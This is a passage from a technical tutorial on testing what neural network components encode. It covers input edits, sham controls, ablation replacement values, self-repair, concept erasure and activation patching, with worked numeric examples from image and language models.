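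The suppressing patches often came from classes close to the one the neuron helped to recognise. A channel that was important for border collies responded negatively to Leonbergers, another long-haired breed. Hesse and colleagues base this on examples, and each patch has many properties, so further edits are needed to identify which one suppresses the neuron. Still, a test of a "dog" neuron should both remove dogs and add things likely to suppress the neuron, such as cats.

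A network can also use the absence of a feature as a proxy. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. They then penalised a network for relying on the patch when it predicted "benign". When they reversed the pairing, the network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising its reliance on the missing patch as well raised the figure to 43%.

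### Swapping patches between a neuron's preferred patterns

If a neuron responds to several patterns, each pattern needs its own test. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) collected the 50 image patches that most activated each channel in the later layers of ResNet-50 and sorted each channel's patches into two to five clusters. One channel's patches split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage.

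One experiment tested ten neurons with clearly separate clusters of image patches, replacing the most activating patch in a picture and measuring the change in activation at that spot. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. Patches from the neuron's other cluster, or from an unrelated neuron, lowered it. Placing the matching patch elsewhere in the picture had almost no effect at the original spot, and a further control that altered another region ruled out a general reaction to editing.

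Gupta and Kumar conclude that the clusters are real features that drive the neuron. But the drop with the other cluster's patches is puzzling, because those patches were also among the 50 that excited the neuron most. Perhaps a column patch excites the neuron only among other columns, in which case the neuron responds to a patch together with its surroundings. Testing both kinds of patch in both kinds of surroundings would settle this. The result also rests on ten neurons that Gupta and Kumar chose for their very distinct clusters.

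### Drawing the stimulus from scratch

If a concept is simple enough to draw, a researcher can draw it without any of the things that usually appear with it. The best-known example is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to curves in particular orientations. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of these neurons, 3b:379, showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector.

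Cammarata and colleagues drew plain curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some of the drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. A bare arc has no hands or numerals, so a response to clocks cannot explain this activation. Changing the curve's colour or filling in the shape had little effect on the activation. Each neuron in the family responded most strongly to a different orientation, and together they covered nearly the full circle.

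The neurons responded to curves with such a wide range of radii that they might have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. To check, Cammarata and colleagues tested them on drawings of angles. The neurons responded when one arm of the angle lined up with the curve they preferred, and responded more strongly as the corner became rounder. This supports the view that they detect curves rather than any shape with the right orientation, though it also shows that they respond partially to straight edges.

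A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), tested hand-built curve neurons on the same kind of drawings. They behaved much like the natural ones across radii and orientations. Drawings made this comparison possible because their properties are known exactly, which is rarely true of photographs. But the drawings are unlike anything in the network's training data, so the result needs to be confirmed on real pictures. The method is also of little use for a concept such as "social gathering", which nobody can reduce to a few adjustable numbers.

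### Editing text

Text is hard to edit because small changes in wording can alter several meanings at once. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) therefore used human editors. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different, which produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five crowdworkers then labelled each text, so that readers rather than editors decided whether an edit worked.

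One toy example is a restaurant review that reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and gives four stars out of five. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two stars, and making the waiter friendly raises it to five. Deleting the mention of the food leaves its quality unknown and lowers the rating to three. A neuron for "bad food" should respond when the lobster is made terrible, but not when the mention of the food is deleted.

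For each pair of original and edited reviews, Abraham and colleagues measured the effect of the edit by subtracting the model's output on the original from its output on the edited version. They used these effects to judge methods that claim to estimate a concept's influence without edited texts. Most of those methods did no better than a simple baseline, which looked up a different review with the desired ratings and compared the outputs. The same pairs can be used to test a neuron by comparing its activations instead of the model's outputs.

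That baseline is a form of matching. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) explains that some approximation is unavoidable because nobody can observe the review that the same diner would have written after the same meal with a politer waiter. Researchers can either ask a person to edit the review as they imagine it would have read, or find a real review that agrees on every recorded aspect except service. In the CEBaB training data, human edits gave 19,684 pairs and matching gave 74,574. Matching takes less work and the texts are natural, but two reviews that agree on the other three aspects may still differ in length, style and other unrecorded ways. Human edits are the better choice when those differences could affect the component.

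Language models can now write the edits as well. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had one model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with a single concept changed or removed. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited her skills or age, never her gender. When only the genders were swapped, it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time, even though the skills and age it had cited before now belonged to the man.

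Edits written by a language model are suitable when a test needs thousands of pairs and the concept is simple, such as an age or a place name. Human editors are safer for concepts like irony or politeness, where a model may also polish the rest of the text in ways that are easy to miss.

### When an edit goes wrong

Edits most often fail by changing more or less than intended. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' examples, the image editor sometimes left part of the object behind and sometimes altered unrelated features. Researchers can check for these failures by labeling every relevant property, not just the target, before and after the edit. CEBaB's ratings allow this because workers rated all four aspects of each text. If an edit to the food aspect also changed the service rating, a researcher can drop the pair.

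For pictures, Golbari and colleagues had a vision-language model confirm that the concept was gone, but some regions that passed their selection still turned out to be false. These were often regions for broad properties such as "sky" or "reflection", and many of the cases involved negative pictures that still contained the concept. People should therefore also inspect a sample of the edits, without knowing the activations, because otherwise they may find fault only with edits that gave an unwelcome result. Editing in both directions also helps to detect side effects. Removing a dog from a lawn and adding one to an empty lawn should each change the invented neuron's activation by about 0.20, and a large difference between the sizes of the two changes suggests that one of the edits had a side effect.

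A successful edit can also mislead if the neuron responds to traces of the editing. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that their editor sometimes returned pictures at a different resolution, which may lower activations by itself. Invisible traces could matter too, since barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve moved the activation by several standard deviations in *Curve Detectors*.

The check here is a sham edit, which puts the picture through the same process but changes something irrelevant. Suppose that removing a dog lowers a neuron from 0.90 to 0.50, while removing a bench of the same size from the same pictures lowers it to 0.75. Then

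effect of the dog = (0.90 − 0.50) − (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.25

and the remaining 0.15 comes from the editing, or from losing any object at all. Hesse and colleagues' random patches served the same purpose. Repeating the test with a second editor guards against traces that appear only when the first one removes a dog.

The hardest concepts to edit are those that cannot change alone. Changing a candidate's age, for example, also changes the experience that a reader infers, even if no other word changes. In an example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5's explanation for one of its choices was that a 54-year-old probably had more experience. This casts doubt on their assumption that each concept in a question can change without affecting the others. Drawn stimuli have the same problem, because a tight curve contains more orientations than a gentle one. So do bird datasets, because their attributes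 are correlated.

Before editing, it helps to list the properties that depend on the concept and decide whether each is part of it. Fur is arguably part of what makes a picture show a dog, so it is fair to remove both together, but a lead is separate. A separate property should be explicitly held fixed or varied alone. For example, stating that both job candidates have ten years of experience lets age change by itself, within limits, and changing the years of experience at a fixed age measures the effect of experience. If neither is possible, the claim should cover both properties, as in "dog or dog-like fur", because no edit has separated them.

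Some attributes are hard to change by editing the text. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, point out that it is often unclear how a text would read with one attribute changed and all else equal, and that some changes would describe implausible events. They instead alter the network's internal representation of the text, which avoids having to write the edited text but is no longer an input edit.

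### A response is not a use

Even well-designed input edits don't establish whether the network uses what the neuron encodes. Each edit also changes the activations of many other components, and any of them could be responsible for the effect on the output.

Measuring the output as well does not solve this. If removing the dog lowers both the neuron's activation and the score for "dog", the edit may have caused both changes separately. A small example makes the point exact. Let two neurons have the same activation on every input, a₁ = a₂, and let the score be

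y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1

Neuron a₁ has no effect on y, but editing the input cannot reveal this. Every possible edit changes a₁, a₂ and y by the same amount, so the two neurons look equally important. The test is to change a₁ directly while keeping the input fixed.

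## Removing the component

Ablation changes a component's activation without changing the input, so it can distinguish the two neurons described at the end of the last section. Ablating a₂ changes the score y, but ablating a₁ does not, because a₁ has a weight of zero.

The apparent size of the effect of removing a component depends on the replacement value, the exact point in the network where the researcher inserts it, the measure used, and the comparisons made.

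### The replacement value

Suppose a neuron activates at 12 on pictures with a dog and 10 on all others, and half the pictures contain a dog. The next unit subtracts 11, so it outputs +1 for a dog and −1 for no dog. The table shows how four common replacements for the neuron's activation, written ã, affect that unit. E is an average over inputs, and L measures how far the output moves from its ordinary value.

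| Replacement | Formula | The next unit's output | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ã = 0 | −11 on every picture | 122 |
| Mean | ã = E[a(X)] = 11 | 0 on every picture | 1 |
| Resampled | ã = a(X′), with X′ drawn at random | +1 or −1 at random | 2 |
| Optimised constant | ã = the c that minimises E[L(f(X with a ← c), f(X))] | 0 on every picture, if L is squared error | 1 |

All four methods remove the same information, whether there is a dog, but zeroing seems to do 122 times as much damage as substituting the mean.

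Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain such gaps by distinguishing deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. Spoofing makes later layers respond as if the input were a different one, or unlike anything in training. Zeroing the neuron also removes its constant part, the 11 that the next unit depends on. Replacing the activation with its mean keeps that part and removes only the variation, though the mean may be a value that no picture produces, as 11 is here. Resampling uses real activations, but each one carries information from another picture, so half the time the next unit receives a value that clearly indicates the wrong answer. The result is noisy, so researchers have to average over many draws.

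The optimised constant does the least damage of any replacement that ignores the input, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture can't do less damage on average than the best constant. Finding that constant takes a search, and the result depends on the mix of inputs. If 90% of the pictures contained a dog, the best constant would be 11.8 and the mean squared change would be only 0.36, even though the next unit would rely on the neuron exactly as before. The test pictures should therefore be balanced.

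Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences like "When Ann and Tom sat down, Ann passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Tom". For the median component, substituting the optimised constant had 11.1% of the effect of zeroing, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of substituting the mean. Most of the effect measured by the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than from the lost information.

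Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Take two inputs, x and x′, that differ only in the concept. Let m be the midpoint of the component's two activations and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The dose is then

λ = 2(m − ã)/Δ

which is 1 for the ordinary activation, 0 when no signal about the concept remains, and −1 for the activation from x′. Zeroing the example neuron on a dog picture gives λ = 2 × 11/(−2) = −11. The researcher meant to remove the dog signal but has reversed it and made it eleven times as strong.

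Zeroing can also produce a false positive. If a component gave the same large value on every input, it would carry no information about the input, but zeroing it could still badly degrade the network's performance, while replacing it with its mean would change nothing. A large effect from zeroing and a small one from the mean suggest that later layers depend on the constant part of the component's output. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a pruned model needed more of the original components to perform well when the rest were zeroed than when they were set to their means.

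### The measure and the comparisons

Removing almost any component does some damage, so a drop on the target task is weak evidence by itself. For the dog neuron, the target task could be recognising dogs, measured by the score for "dog". Testing an off-target task, such as recognising bicycles, shows whether the removal has harmed the network in general. The researcher also removes other neurons from the same layer in the same way, as matched controls. If the researcher picked the neuron because its removal had a large effect, the final test also needs new pictures, since the largest of many noisy effects is partly due to luck.

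*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used all these checks on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. The target task was copying. Each prompt contained four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to predict the fourth. The off-target task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Huang zeroed one head at a time and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer in nats, where a fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

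The first problem was the hook, the piece of code that intercepts an activation at a chosen point. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces its own list of numbers z, and an output projection then combines them:

output = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

Setting z₃ to zero before the projection removes the third head. Some code that Huang audited instead zeroed the third of twelve equal slices of the output, after the projection had mixed all the heads. This faulty method produces a normal-looking ranking, but its effects were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct method across the 144 heads (r = 0.057), and the two methods' five most important heads did not overlap.

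With the correct hook, Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect as the chosen set, so these heads matter for copying.

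The evidence that these heads matter for copying in particular is much weaker. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by an average of 0.273 nats, leaving a difference of 0.139 between the two tasks. About 8% of the random sets showed a difference at least that large (p = 0.078). In a rerun with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which feed every later layer, so removing them could plausibly have damaged the network's performance in general. Zeroing may have made that damage worse, and Huang did not repeat the test using means or resampled values instead.

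The same procedure gave a clear result on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. The model's top five heads affected copying far more than sums (p = 0.001), so the test can detect specificity.

### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the sums. Had Huang measured accuracy, both figures would have hidden effects.

On the copying task, the mean log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. If removing a head lowers that probability to 0.29, the right word will often still be the model's first choice, so accuracy will hardly change. This is a ceiling effect. When accuracy starts near 100%, severe damage can still lower it, but a loss of confidence that leaves the first choice the same does not.

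A floor effect is more misleading, because it can make general damage look specific. Accuracy on sums was already 0%, so any head whose removal lowered copying accuracy would have appeared to affect copying but not arithmetic. Huang found the damage to arithmetic by measuring the log-probability of the correct sums, which averaged −7.44 and could still fall.

### When the network makes up for the loss

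Ablation can also miss components that matter. Suppose two neurons both detect dogs, and the network uses whichever activation is larger. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither was needed, even though removing both would leave the network unable to recognise dogs.

In language models, later components often change their output after an ablation in a way that offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

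self-repair = change in the output − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, which is its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Later layers can make up for much of the effect of removing a component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the removal.

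Some of the compensation for a removed head happens without any other component taking over. Before producing its answer, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and have more effect on the answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

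Other cases do seem to involve backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the heads that supply the name in sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. Three heads in GPT-2 small are mainly responsible for this, but removing all three changed the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight other heads made up for the loss. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

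A backup that is inactive in the intact network looks the same as an irrelevant head when a researcher removes it alone. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head u twice, with the main heads S present and with them gone:

score(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone

This score separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. The score works only if the researcher already knows the main heads.

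Ahmad and colleagues dispute that other components compensate for the removed one. In their account, some later components always counteract a signal, and removing the signal merely stops them from doing so. If a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

They tested this on four models judging whether statements were true, by changing the dose λ in the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in a straight line,

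contribution = own + γλ

where own is a constant for each direction and γ is its response to the dose. In 52 of them γ was negative, so they opposed the signal in the intact model as well. A backup that switched on only after a failure would give a bend rather than a line. They had picked directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, however, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

If another component acts as a counterweight, cancelling part of the head's output, the small effect of 0.3 is the head's correct net contribution. But if the other component is a backup that takes over when the head is removed, 0.3 is too low, because the head was producing the whole effect before the ablation.

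In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found both mechanisms, in proportions that varied with model size. They studied six Pythia models trained on the same data, and in each one they removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss and gained another 0.05 logits, while the lead in the 12-billion-parameter model fell by 0.38. Weaker suppression by later heads offset about 73% of the loss in the small model and little more than 10% in the large one. An ablation that seems harmless in a small model is therefore poor evidence that it would be harmless in a larger one.

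They also ran the ablation while holding the heads that normally respond to it, the backup and suppressing heads, at their ordinary outputs. Any ablation study can use this check. In the smallest model, removing a contribution of 0.80 logits had caused no visible damage, but with those heads held fixed, 0.73 of the loss appeared in the output.

In image networks, information can also spread beyond the location where a researcher removes it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took pictures of birds whose backgrounds correlated with the type of bird, and made copies without the background cue. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. This undid much of the cue's effect on the answer in earlier layers, but little of it in late layers. A researcher who replaced only the activations over a lawn in a late layer could therefore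 wrongly conclude that the grass had no influence on the answer.

### Erasing a concept

The reverse experiment starts with a concept and removes it from a layer's activations, however many neurons it is spread across. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe to find a property in BERT's activations and then removed the direction that the probe used. If w is that direction, with length 1, and h the activation, the edited activation is

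h′ = h − (w · h)w

The researchers trained a linear probe on BERT's representations, removed the probe's direction, and repeated both steps on the result until no linear probe beat guessing the most common class. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then checked how well BERT could still predict words.

Erasing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Erasing information about phrase boundaries left word-prediction accuracy at 94%, even though a probe could tell where phrases began with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The last layer therefore encoded phrase boundaries, but the final step of prediction did not use them. Ablating a single neuron could not have shown this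 for information spread over a whole layer.

INLP is a blunt tool, though. To erase grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from a space of 768. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment, random removal did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties they tested. They compared it with mean projection, which removes one direction per class, and with LEACE, which makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies

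Cov(h′, z) = 0

where z is the concept. Once this covariance is zero, no linear probe can recover the concept, as *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains.

Removing detailed part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy to 65% with mean projection and 71% with LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 94%. Giving the correct labels back to the model raised accuracy to about 97%. BERT therefore uses this information, but much less than the 15% accuracy after INLP would suggest.

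LEACE does not guarantee the removal of information that only a nonlinear probe can read. *LIBERTy* (2026) points out that erasure needs the concept to have a natural "absent" state. A patient can lack a symptom, but it is unclear how the model would interpret a text about a person with no occupation value. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scored interventions on BERT by how completely they changed the target property and how little they changed another one. INLP and a related erasure method did far worse on the combined score than methods that replaced one value with another, such as singular with plural.

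Erasure can also remove a concept's companions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may rely partly on correlated features even when the concept's own features would classify every example perfectly. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, one for dog and one for grass, each +1 or −1, and the network uses only the first. Since the two usually agree, a probe for grass might learn the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). For a dog on grass, h = (1, 1) and w · h = 1.4, so

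h′ = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

The dog number has dropped from 1 to 0.16. The score for "dog" drops with it, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network was using grass.

LEACE has the same difficulty. It makes every number in h′ uncorrelated with grass, so if most dogs in the data stand on grass, it must alter the dog number too. One remedy is to fit the eraser on the balanced pictures of a crossed design, where dogs and grass are independent. A newer method, SPLINCE, adds a constraint that preserves the activations' covariance with the main task, according to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026).

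### Why ablation cannot identify content

Even if an ablation avoids all these errors and shows that the network needs the neuron labelled "dog" to recognise dogs, the neuron may still detect grass rather than dogs.

In the first section's example, a grass neuron was right about dogs 95% of the time and a real dog detector 90%. If one network relies entirely on the grass neuron and another on the dog detector, removing either neuron reduces its network's accuracy to chance, 50%. Removing the grass neuron therefore causes the larger drop, 45 points compared with 40. The controls don't distinguish the two neurons either, because removing the grass neuron may leave bicycle recognition intact and removing its neighbours may have no effect, just as with a real dog detector.

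One could look at which pictures the ablation affects most. In the simplest case, where the score depends on the neuron through a fixed weight w, the effect on a picture x is

w × (a(x) − ã)

When the replacement value is constant, only a(x) differs between pictures, so sorting the effects by picture shows what activates the neuron. Input edits can show this without any ablation. The ablation adds w, which measures how strongly the network depends on the neuron.

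Quirke's clock-arithmetic heads show the same gap in a real model. Ablation suggested that the heads carried the instruction to add or subtract. That interpretation failed only when Quirke used a replacement whose content was copied from another problem.

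## Swapping activations between inputs

Ablation removes whatever a component carries. Activation patching replaces it with what the same component carried on a different input, so a hypothesis about the content predicts one particular new answer instead of just a worse one. The steps are:

1. Run the network on the source and store the component's activation.
2. Run the network on the base, and overwrite the component's activation with the stored one.
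3. Let the rest of the run continue as usual.
4. Compare the output with the one that the hypothesis predicts.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y, stores the result in one hidden neuron, and then adds z. The base input is [1, 3, 5], which sums to 9, and the source input is [4, 5, 6], which sums to 15. If the hypothesis is right, the neuron holds 4 + 5 = 9 on the source, and copying that value into the base run should make the network output 9 + 5 = 14. The network is unlikely to output 14 by accident, because it is the wrong answer for both inputs.

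Several hypotheses can still fit the result from a single pair of inputs. The table adds two more sources and shows what the patched network would output for the base [1, 3, 5] under each hypothesis about what the neuron represents.

| What the neuron holds | Source [4, 5, 6] | Source [5, 5, 6] | Source [2, 2, 9] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| x | 12 | 13 | 10 |
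| y + z | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| x + y | 14 | 15 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 | 13 |

The first source can't distinguish a neuron that holds x from one that holds y + z, since both give 12. The second source separates all five possibilities. The third has the same x + y as the base, so the hypothesis predicts no change, and a neuron that does nothing also passes.

### Scoring a swap

In a language model, a patch often moves the output only part of the way. Researchers then measure recovery,

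R = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a number that summarises one run, such as the logit for "dog" minus the logit for "cat". The clean run uses an input whose answer is "dog", and the corrupted run uses a similar input with the relevant property changed. The patched run is the corrupted one with the component's clean activation written in. If the three values are 4, −2 and 2.5, then R = 4.5/6 = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it restored the clean output completely. R can also exceed 1 or fall below 0. It becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted values are close, because a tiny random change can then look like full recovery.

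A patch can also reverse which of "dog" and "cat" is more likely by disrupting the output so much that neither word is likely. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, therefore counted a change of answer only if the two words together still had a probability of at least 0.30. Under this rule, writing in a random vector changed the answer only about 2% of the time.

When the hypothesis predicts an exact answer, the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy. For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

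IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(b with a ← a(s)) = h(b with Z ← Z(s)) ]

Here f is the network, a is the component's activation, h is the computation the researcher believes the network performs, and Z is the concept's value in that computation. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. In the addition example, Z is x + y and the right-hand side is 14.

IIA can show that a hypothesis is wrong when ordinary accuracy wouldn't reveal it. As the Stanford AI Lab notes, a network may answer every normal input correctly and still have a low IIA, because it reaches its answers in a different way from the one hypothesized. An IIA score also has to be compared with chance. With two equally likely answers, guessing gives 50%, so an IIA of 60% is weak support for the hypothesis.

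Researchers usually discard pairs where the network answers the base or source input incorrectly, because it is unclear what a patch should do in those cases. Discarding them makes failures easier to interpret but limits the claim to inputs the network handles correctly.

### Restoring and corrupting

A patch can copy activations from the clean input's run into the corrupted input's run, or the reverse. Suppose two networks each have two neurons, A and B, that respond to dogs. The first network answers "dog" only if both neurons are active, and the second answers "dog" if either is. The clean input is a picture of a dog, and the corrupted input is the same picture without the dog.

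| | Restore A's clean activation in the corrupted run | Insert A's corrupted activation in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Network that needs both neurons | Still "no dog" | Changes to "no dog" |
| Network that needs either neuron | Changes to "dog" | Still "dog" |

Restoring A's clean activation while B stays corrupted tests whether A is sufficient to bring back the answer. Inserting a corrupted activation into A while B stays intact tests whether A is necessary for the answer. Either test alone would make A seem irrelevant in one of the two networks. Backup heads, described in the last section, make a network behave more like the one in the second row, so a component that seems unimportant when corrupted may have a large effect when restored.

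This kind of sufficiency is limited. The two pictures are identical except for the dog, and A may restore the answer only with the help of features they share, such as the lighting and background. A different corrupted picture could give a different result.

In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the network's activations with random noise instead of swapping in activations from another input. They then restore some of the original activations to see which ones bring the answer back. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, objects that the noise puts the network in a state it never normally enters. The noise may also have no effect if the activations are much larger than it. An activation taken from a real input avoids both problems for the component being replaced. Its combination with the other activations can still be unnatural, for example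 when a dog neuron is strongly active while every neuron for fur and paws is silent.

### The pair decides what the test is about

A patch copies everything the component holds, so the result depends on how the base and source differ. Suppose the base shows an empty street, and the network uses one neuron to decide whether to answer "dog".

| Source | Patched answer if the neuron holds "dog" | Patched answer if it holds "grass" |
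|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | "Dog" | "Dog" |
| Dog on sand | "Dog" | "No dog" |
| Empty lawn | "No dog" | "Dog" |
| Another empty street | "No dog" | "No dog" |

Only the dog on sand and the empty lawn can distinguish the two labels. Each forms a conflict pair with the base, because the concept and its proxy predict different answers for that pair.

If 90% of the pairs in a test use a dog on a lawn or another empty street, a neuron that responds purely to grass will score

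IIA = 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%

A real dog detector whose patches work 85% of the time on every kind of pair will score 85% overall and look worse than the grass neuron. On the conflict pairs alone, the grass neuron scores 0% and the dog detector scores 85%. Researchers should therefore report the conflict pairs separately and build enough of them for that score to be reliable.

Thavarasa and Sukumar built such pairs for a language model prompted to output "dog" if a number was greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. They wanted to know which layers carry the result of the comparison (true or false) and which carry the answer word. Under one fixed rule, each result always comes with the same word, so they also wrote prompts with the two words swapped. In every base, the number was greater than 5 and the answer was "dog".

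| Source | Result of the test | Source's own answer | Patched answer if the layer carries the result | Patched answer if it carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, small number | False | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped rule, large number | True | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Swapped rule, small number | False | Dog | Cat | Dog |

One experiment patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, in Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. In layers 20 to 22, swapping in the rule with a large number never changed the answer, while swapping in the rule with a small number changed it at least 97% of the time. At layer 23, the large-number rule changed the answer 99% of the time and the small-number rule 0% of the time. The residual stream therefore carried the result of the test up to layer 22 and the word at layer 23.

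Ordinary pairs would have hidden this boundary. In another model, Qwen3-8B, a source with the same rule and a small number changed the answer at least 95% of the time from layer 23 on, although the word took over from the result only around layer 30. The same problem caused the study's one failure. Thavarasa and Sukumar had decided in advance to test the layer where ordinary pairs had the largest effect, and to require that the swapped rule with a small number change the answer at least 60% of the time there. Of 18 combinations of model and language, 17 passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil reached 57% because the layer was chosen based on tiny differences between nearly perfect scores and was too late in the network, but it passed at an earlier layer.

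These pairs don't rule out another proxy, which is that the layers might carry the number itself and later layers then compare it with 5. One could test this with a source whose rule has a threshold of 3 and whose number is 4. The source's comparison is true because 4 is greater than 3, so a layer that carries the result would leave the base's answer as "dog". A layer that carries the number 4 would change the answer to "cat", since 4 is less than 5. Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that they did not run a test across thresholds.

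Patching at the number's own position changed the answer 83% of the time in layer 14 and 75% in layer 15, but had no effect by layer 20. Later layers therefore no longer used the number from its original position, though a copy could have moved to the last token. These figures also show that patching doesn't identify where the network computes something, because patching a component that only passes the result along can change the answer as often as patching the one that computed it.

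In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) similarly separated the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question from its letter. They replaced the usual letters with random ones, which changes the letter but not the position. In one run on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, their method worked best at layer 17 for the position and layer 24 for the letter.

### Pairs that should change the output and pairs that should not

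Some pairs of inputs differ in the value of a given concept, and others share it. When they share it, the patch should leave the output unchanged, so a patch that does nothing gets a perfect score on these pairs. Chang and colleagues point out that earlier studies mixed the two kinds of pairs, which can give a useless patch a high average score.

One of their tasks shows how large this effect can be. The input is four symbols, W, X, Y and Z, each from a set of 100. The network must answer yes if W = X and Y = Z are both true or both false, and no otherwise. If someone drew the symbols at random, W would equal X in only 1% of inputs. The truth of W = X would then differ between base and source in

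2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 2%

of pairs. A patch that did nothing would therefore have an IIA of 98%.

Chang and colleagues instead built separate test sets of 1,000 change pairs and 1,000 no-change pairs for each of the two equalities. The network had 48 hidden neurons, and in one run their method patched six of them for W = X and five for Y = Z. Over ten runs, the average interchange intervention accuracy for W = X was 99.2% on change pairs and 99.9% on no-change pairs. For Y = Z, the averages were 99.1% and 99.0%. These high accuracies imply that the patches must have transferred each equality without disturbing much else.

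No-change pairs are still needed because they catch components that carry information beyond the concept. In the addition example, swapping the activation of a neuron that holds the whole sum changes the output from 9 to 13 when the source is [2, 2, 9], even though x + y is the same. The source must differ from the base in something other than the concept that affects the output, since any component would pass if the two inputs were identical. For the dog neuron, the empty street and the empty lawn make a good no-change pair because the proxy changes while the concept stays the same.

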